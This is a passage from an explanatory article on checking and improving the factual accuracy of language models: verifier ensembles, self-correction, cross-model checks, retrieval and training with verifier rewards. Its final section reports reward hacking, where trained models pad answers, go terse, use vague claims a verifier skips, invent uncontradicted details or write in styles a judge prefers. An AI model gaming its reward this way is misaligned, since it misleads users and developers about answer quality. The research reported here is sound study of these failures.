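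A plain average gives bad verifiers as much weight as good ones. Learning better weights normally takes thousands of labelled answers, so Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and two verifiers each judge 80 percent of answers correctly and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ percent of the time. Two verifiers that guessed at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the 68 percent agreement could calculate the 80 percent accuracy, provided the verifiers were equally accurate and better than chance.

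Weaver does this for all pairs of verifiers at once, so they do not need to be equally good. It turns every score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the least useful verifiers, and estimates the probability that each answer is right. It needs labels for only 1 percent of the questions, mainly to estimate how many answers are right overall.

The table gives results for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right. No selection method can exceed this share.

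| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | MMLU, college subjects | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked verifiers | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| At least one right answer | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

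Weaver came within 2 points of the limit on both MMLU tests. On three of the four tests, the plain average did worse than a majority vote that used no verifier. The limit is high partly because all the tests except MATH500 are multiple choice. In 100 tries, an unsure model will often pick the right answer at least once from four options, but usually not from 365 dates.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by their ratio of right to wrong answers and fitting separate weights for each group. A system in ordinary use would have to estimate that ratio, because it wouldn't know which answers were right.

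Weaver's estimates depend on the verifiers' errors being independent. If several verifiers learned the same false claim, or all score long answers higher, they will agree for that reason, and Weaver will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw diminishing returns as they added verifiers and attribute this to shared biases on hard questions.

### When a model checks its own answer

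In the table above, self-verification, which used no separate verifier, did no better than taking the first answer. A model checking its own answer uses the same weights that produced it, so it has the same gaps and false associations. If the model's training text misprinted Moss's birthday, the model will state the wrong date and then confirm it. The draft answer can add to the problem, because a model continuing a text tends to stay consistent with it.

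Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large gains from such methods, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model that already had the right answer was never asked to revise it. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help.

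| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds without help | With correct answers used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without help, accuracy fell in every row. The gains with help can be misleading because CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Once an answer is known to be wrong, the model can guess among the other four, and then among three. Random guessing would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached with help. HotpotQA, which the models answered from memory, is the closest of these tests to factual recall, but Huang and colleagues used only 100 of its questions.

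In another test, three copies of ChatGPT debated by reading and criticising one another's answers. After nine responses, the debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent. The criticism added no benefit beyond that of generating several answers, and seems to have done some harm.

Newer models are better at revising their answers, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them without tools or outside feedback. The clearest gains came on SAT, a puzzle where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and every model improved significantly.

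On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which need expert knowledge as well as reasoning, all five models improved a little, but only two improved significantly. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5 to 20.0 percent correct, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 16.5 to 23.5. DeepSeek changed 15 percent of all answers from wrong to right, but it also changed 8.5 percent from right to wrong, which was almost two-thirds of the answers it had first got right. Across the five models, this share ranged from 27 to 77 percent, compared with at most 6 percent on SAT. Many of the right first answers may have been lucky guesses, which would have given the models little basis for keeping them.

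Stav and colleagues conclude that how well self-correction works depends on the task. Among a set of reasoning tasks, those that language-model judges rated as easier to check showed larger gains from self-correction. An isolated fact, such as the date "4 October", is hard to check because nothing in it shows whether it is right. Self-checking can still help if the model has learned the fact but misstated it.

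Stronger models may also be worse at fixing the errors they make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one and suggests that the stronger model's errors were "deeper". The comparison covers only three models, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors.

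### Asking a second model

A second model can catch errors that the first can't, if it has different knowledge. Suppose 10 of a generator's 100 answers are wrong and a second model accepts a fifth of wrong answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it accepts 2 of the 10. If the two models share the misconceptions behind 5 of the errors, it accepts those 5 and one of the others, for a total of 6. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 showed this kind of overlap on stock index values.

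Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to get a second opinion. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the software records how probable the second model found each token of that answer. It writes nothing itself. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})\Big)$$

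where $x$ is the question, $y_1 \dots y_T$ the answer and $p_v$ the second model's probability. This is the exponential of the cross-entropy from pretraining, applied to another model's answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B finds "1942" improbable, so the perplexity is high and the software can flag the answer. A related measure, cross-model entropy, records how uncertain the second model was at each token, whatever the first model wrote.

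On the multiple-choice test MMLU, cross-model perplexity ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent for the first model's own uncertainty and 50 percent for guessing. Results were mixed on trivia questions answered from memory. The table gives the four model pairs from the paper's main table, with the better of two measures in each column.

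| First model | Second model | First model's own uncertainty | Second model's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Llama-3 8B | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | 82.3% | 74.8% |

The second model helped in the two pairs from the same family and did worse than the first model's own uncertainty in the two mixed pairs. If a different design were enough to make a check independent, the mixed pairs should have done better. The same-family pairs also had larger accuracy gaps: the second model was 25 and 38 points more accurate than the first, compared with 17 and 8 points in the mixed pairs. Four pairs are too few to show that the accuracy gap explains the results, but Gorbett and Jana also conclude that a stronger second model helps with open questions. On MMLU, they found no link between the accuracy gap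 and the quality of the signal, and suggest that differences in design matter more there.

Having the second model write its own answer and comparing it with the first model's answer worked better than perplexity, but took 10 to 100 times as much compute, or more. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment compared two answers from one model and abstained when they disagreed. It can catch guesses that vary, but not an error that the model makes every time.

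### Adding evidence

A search tool can supply a fact that neither the generator nor the verifier has learned, which changing the training objective cannot do. In tests by Guan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, checks were much more accurate with relevant evidence than without it.

The verifier gains most when the generator hasn't seen the evidence. Gorbett and Jana also ran their trivia test with a supporting passage in the question, so both models read it. In the two pairs that their main table lists with and without the passage, the passage raised the generator's accuracy from 21 to 41 percent and from 42 to 55 percent. The verifier's ability to spot the remaining errors barely changed, going from 81.7 to 82.5 percent in one pair and from 80.6 to 78.9 percent in the other. Once the generator has used a passage, a verifier that reads the same passage may not catch the errors that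 remain.

Evidence also changes which procedure works best. Suppose a search finds the public record of Moss's birth. A verifier with the record can reject every wrong date, but with best-of-100, the samples will include the right date only 24 percent of the time, and the system has to abstain otherwise. With check-then-revise, the generator can copy the date from the record instead of having to guess it. But if the record contains a misprint, the revision will replace a correct date with a wrong one.

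## Using a verifier's verdict as the generator's reward

Checking every answer before a user sees it takes computing time on every question. A developer can instead use the verifier during training to make the generator less likely to write what the verifier would reject. Tian and colleagues (2023) used FActScore scores to pair more factual answers with less factual ones, then trained a model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, class this as offline training because the pairs come from answers collected beforehand. In online training, the generator writes new answers throughout training and the verifier scores them.

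### The objective

Online training repeats a short cycle. The generator writes several answers to a question, and the verifier gives each one a reward. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers that of the others, usually with GRPO. A penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its starting point. For a question $x$, training tries to maximise

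$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $q_\theta$ is the generator in training, $q_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network could represent any distribution, the best one would be

$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

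Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to total 1. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the probability of any passing answer relative to any failing one increases by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model gives a wrong birthday for Ada Moss 90 percent of the time, "I don't know" 9.7 percent of the time, and the right date 0.3 percent of the time. The verifier has the public record and passes both the right date and the abstention. With $\beta$ at 0.5, wrong dates drop to 55 percent of answers, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 they drop to 0.04 percent. In both cases "I don't know" remains about 32 times as likely as the right date, so the training reduces false birthdays without teaching the generator the real one.

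Training with a stricter verifier that passed only the right date could teach the generator to give that date. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal generator would give it more than 98 percent of the time. But training can't reward the date until the generator produces it, and only about 2 percent of groups of eight answers would contain it.

When the verifier's verdict is the reward, the generator's own false statements become training examples, and training directly lowers the probability of those the verifier catches. Next-token training has no equivalent penalty.

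Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,q^*)$, so the objective is also a form of reverse KL. Developers cannot compute reverse KL against human writing, but they can compute this version because the starting model supplies $q_0$ and the verifier supplies $r$.

### When it helps to learn a verifier first

Developers could skip the verifier and train the generator directly on the labelled answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this ought to work at least as well. A verifier trained on those answers can't contain information that they lack, and sampling more answers from the generator adds none. They prove that if the verifier and the generator can represent the same scoring functions, and training finds the best solution in both cases, both methods produce the same generator.

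In practice, the two routes gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open models, to write summaries that people prefer. They trained one version with DPO directly on pairs of summaries that people had ranked. For the other, they trained a verifier on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and applied DPO with the same settings to the summaries it scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the human data or only part of it.

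Their explanation is that a good verifier can be much simpler than a good generator. For example, a verifier can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a generator has to choose the correct turn at every junction. Networks tend to learn simple rules from limited data, so the first stage produces a simple verifier. The second stage then searches only among generators that score well under some simple verifier, which is a smaller set than all possible generators.

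Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. They first asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and the verifier route improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A verifier for this score has to store the reference summaries, and a generator that had stored them could simply copy them. The verifier route brought no improvement here, although an extra pass of direct training still raised the score slightly.

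They also considered five other explanations, such as the larger number of samples, and found evidence that none of them is complete. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for sampling hardly changed the result. They describe their own hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. All the experiments concern summaries, and none measures factual accuracy.

The argument gives little reason to expect a gain on isolated facts, because a verifier of birthdays has to store the same dates as a generator, much as the ROUGE-L verifier has to store reference summaries. If the verifier learns from the same labelled examples as the generator, using its verdicts as the reward may not help. There is more reason to expect a gain when the verifier can read documents that the generator can't, because its verdicts then contain new information. The three recipes below all use outside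 documents, either during training or to prepare for it.

### Rewarding supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first released their recipe in August 2025. They had found that reasoning models, whose training mostly rewards mathematics and code, were worse at long factual answers than comparable models without that training. On average, the evidence supported 44.7 percent of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 55.0 percent of those made by DeepSeek-V3, which is not one.

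Their verifier is VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence on each checkable claim in an answer. The original version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, and they cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. If an answer contains $T$ checkable claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its reward is

$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

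The first term measures precision and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model compares the answer with a reference model's and judges which is better overall. This term is included because early versions went off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

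They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of its own sampled answers to 3,000 synthetic questions, then trained it on about 4,000 more questions. The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
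|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows compare two additions to the precision reward. Adding a reward for detail raised both figures, but the answers had the lowest win rate as judged by GPT-4o, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term instead lowered precision by a point or two and brought the win rate back above 50 percent.

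The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance but gave detail no weight. Its answers still contained 23 percent more supported claims than the original model's. Part of the reason may be that they added 1 to the denominator of the precision term to avoid dividing by zero. If an answer has no false claims, it earns 0.50 for precision with one true claim and 0.91 with ten, so the term also rewards some detail.

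Precision therefore rose without a loss of detail or judged helpfulness. All six tests concern long factual answers, so they don't measure the effect on other skills, such as mathematics.

Offline training with DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8 percent, but a win rate of only 37.8 percent. The researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision and similar length, with no relevance term, so the fairer comparison is with the online model that they rewarded for precision only. In that comparison, online training leads in win rate by 6 points instead of 17.

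### Rewarding answers without contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) base the reward on one verdict for the whole answer. They took questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected up to ten web pages for each before training began. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR.

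The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. The first column is the share of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support, and the second is the share of short questions answered wrongly when the model could abstain. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's replies on general requests. The last column averages ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, including AlpacaEval.

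| Further training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual samples | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
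| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Using the general quality judge as the reward made long answers less factual. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised this judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The VeriScore reward worked nearly as well as Binary RAR on long answers but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. That baseline seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent such a drop.

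Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims.

On PopQA, the test of short questions about obscure subjects, training made the model more selective about answering but barely changed how many questions it could answer correctly. The trained model abstained 55 percent of the time, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 22 to 40 percent. It therefore answered about 18 percent of all questions correctly, down from about 20. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6 percent, against 20.2 before training.

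An abstention contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. The reward alone therefore gives the model no reason to risk an answer, but the KL penalty preserves its correct answers.

A verdict on the whole answer also favours short answers. Suppose 90 percent of the biographies a model writes contain 20 claims and the rest contain 3, and each claim independently has an 80 percent chance of being true. About 1 percent of the long biographies are free of errors, compared with 51 percent of the short ones. If training kept only the error-free biographies in their original proportions, 83 percent of them would be short.

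Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the penalty was too weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001, a model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. This didn't happen with $\beta$ at 0.003. The safe value seems to differ between models, since they used 0.001 for the main 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B one. In the 4B model, Binary RAR cut unsupported claims from 66.2 to 37.7 percent, and the average on the general tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

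The researchers stopped training if a model lost more than 10 percent on any of the general tests, so those tests are not an independent check on whether its other skills survived. The VeriScore model lost 23 percent on AlpacaEval, so for that model the rule either didn't apply or took effect too late.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

Both recipes so far mainly penalise false claims. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also reward a model for including true claims it can produce.

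The reward is prepared before training starts. The starting model answers each question eight times, a second model splits the answers into claims, and a verifier compares each claim with Wikipedia. Once duplicates and trivial items are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for that question. A small verifier learns from both supported and refuted claims to score a claim's truthfulness without looking anything up.

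During training, a new answer may agree with $c$ items on the checklist, contradict $d$ and omit $m$. If $\bar s$ is the average truthfulness score of its claims, the factual part of the reward is

$$r=\kappa\,\frac{c}{c+d+m}+\gamma\,\frac{c}{c+d}+\mu\,\bar s$$

where the three weights add up to 1. Further terms cover general quality, length and format. This reward needs no web searches during training. It took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with nearly 11 for a parallel version of FActScore, after a one-off preparation of 20 hours.

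The table shows the effect of each part when Qwen2.5-14B is trained directly from its pretrained state. Recall measures how many correct facts an answer contains, up to a fixed number. LongWiki and LongFact test long answers, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
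| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but reduced recall by almost half. Using the checklist alone kept recall high and left precision roughly unchanged. Combining them improved both precision and recall, though precision on LongWiki was 17 points lower than with the truthfulness reward alone.

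The win rate of 94.6 percent was against a weak opponent, a pretrained model with ten examples in its prompt and no post-training. When Li and colleagues also applied the method to the post-trained version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, precision on LongFact rose only from 78.8 to 80.8 percent, while recall rose from 41.2 to 68.6 percent. If recall is the number of correct claims divided by 64, as is usual for this test, these averages imply that false claims per answer rose from about 7 to about 10, even though the error rate fell slightly, because the answers contained many more claims.

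Raising precision did not reduce detail with this recipe, and in the post-trained model most of the gain was in detail. The experiments cover factual writing, so they provide little evidence about other skills. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method teaches no new facts, and that relying on what the starting model already states could reinforce its mistakes. They check the claims against Wikipedia to limit this risk.

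### One reward for hundreds of tokens

GRPO gives each answer a single reward and applies it to every token. If a biography fails because of a wrong date, training lowers the probability of the date along with that of the correct birthplace, the correct profession and the punctuation. Over many samples, the correct details regain some of that probability because they also appear in answers that pass, while the wrong date doesn't. But any one answer provides only a weak signal about the date. BALTO, a method from June 2026, instead assigns credit to individual tokens. False tokens in its data averaged 2.77 percent of a response, or about 14 tokens in a 500-token answer, and GRPO would apply the same penalty to the other 486.

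Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by using a verifier to rewrite the training text and then training on the result with ordinary cross-entropy. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a step is labelled "reliable" if a high enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then edits the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer, so at test time it writes its own labels as it reasons.

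In a check of 1,000 examples, editing raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. When the researchers switched some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable", the trained model wrote longer answers, and the opposite change made them shorter.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with their own versions of the two rewards described above, Binary RAR and VeriScore with relevance and detail terms. The scores are averages over five tests of long answers, using an F1 measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

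| Further training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Training to abstain | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Calibration-Aware Generation ranked first for every model. In a further stage, the smaller Qwen models learned from the largest one, which raised their scores to 66.1 and 70.6. Refusing whole questions did badly because an answer with no supported claims, such as a refusal, scores zero.

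The two rewards barely helped Qwen3-8B here, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In their biographies, the total number of claims fell by more than half while the number of correct claims stayed level. That should have raised the F1 score considerably, yet Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 on biographies before Binary RAR and 40.1 after. The two teams probably trained or tested the method differently, so the table is better evidence that Calibration-Aware Generation works than that it beats the other methods at their best.

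The training also shortened the final answers of the three Qwen models by 56 to 63 percent. The F1 measure gives no credit for supported claims beyond the typical number for each test, so a model can leave out the extra claims without losing points, even though a user who wanted a thorough answer might want them. Results on short-answer questions and general chat were good, but they don't cover mathematics or code.

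### How training exploits a verifier

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without improving the quality that the reward is supposed to measure. The padded answers about immigration law and the very short answers under a weak penalty are examples. Other examples come from what a verifier can't detect.

VeriScore may skip a vague sentence such as "Moss had a lasting influence on her field", so a model can replace a risky claim with one like it without lowering precision. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model tended towards general, superficial descriptions and correct but irrelevant information. Binary RAR can instead reward invented details. If none of the retrieved passages mentions where Moss went to school, an invented school contradicts nothing and earns full reward. Their tests counted unsupported claims as errors, and the error rate still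 fell sharply, so Binary RAR can't have mainly taught the model to invent such details.

Small changes to the reward brought the problems back. The researchers tried converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50 percent threshold, rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and asking the verifier to rate factuality from 0 to 10. All three made the model less useful. In the last case, the model learned to get higher ratings by writing in styles the verifier preferred.

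Even without such drift, a verifier's mistakes limit what training can achieve. In the earlier best-of-n example, extra samples couldn't raise accuracy above about 63 percent, because the verifier passed some wrong answers. Training against that verifier has the same ceiling if the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict. As the penalty weakens, the ideal distribution $q^*$ approaches the starting model's accepted answers in their original proportions, and about 63 percent of those are right. A real network could end up above or below that figure, because it generalises from the answers it sees. If the accepted errors share a feature, such as a confident tone or an obscure subject, the network may learn to produce more of them.

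The usual tests can miss this because they rely on similar verifiers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final evaluation, with different models doing the extraction and checking. They say they did not have people check the results because it would have cost an estimated $4 per answer, and they acknowledge that training might have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks. Li and colleagues' small verifier does not retrieve evidence, while their final tests do, so the two are less likely to share mistakes. But their verifier was trained on labels from another automatic verifier, so errors in those labels could still affect the reward.
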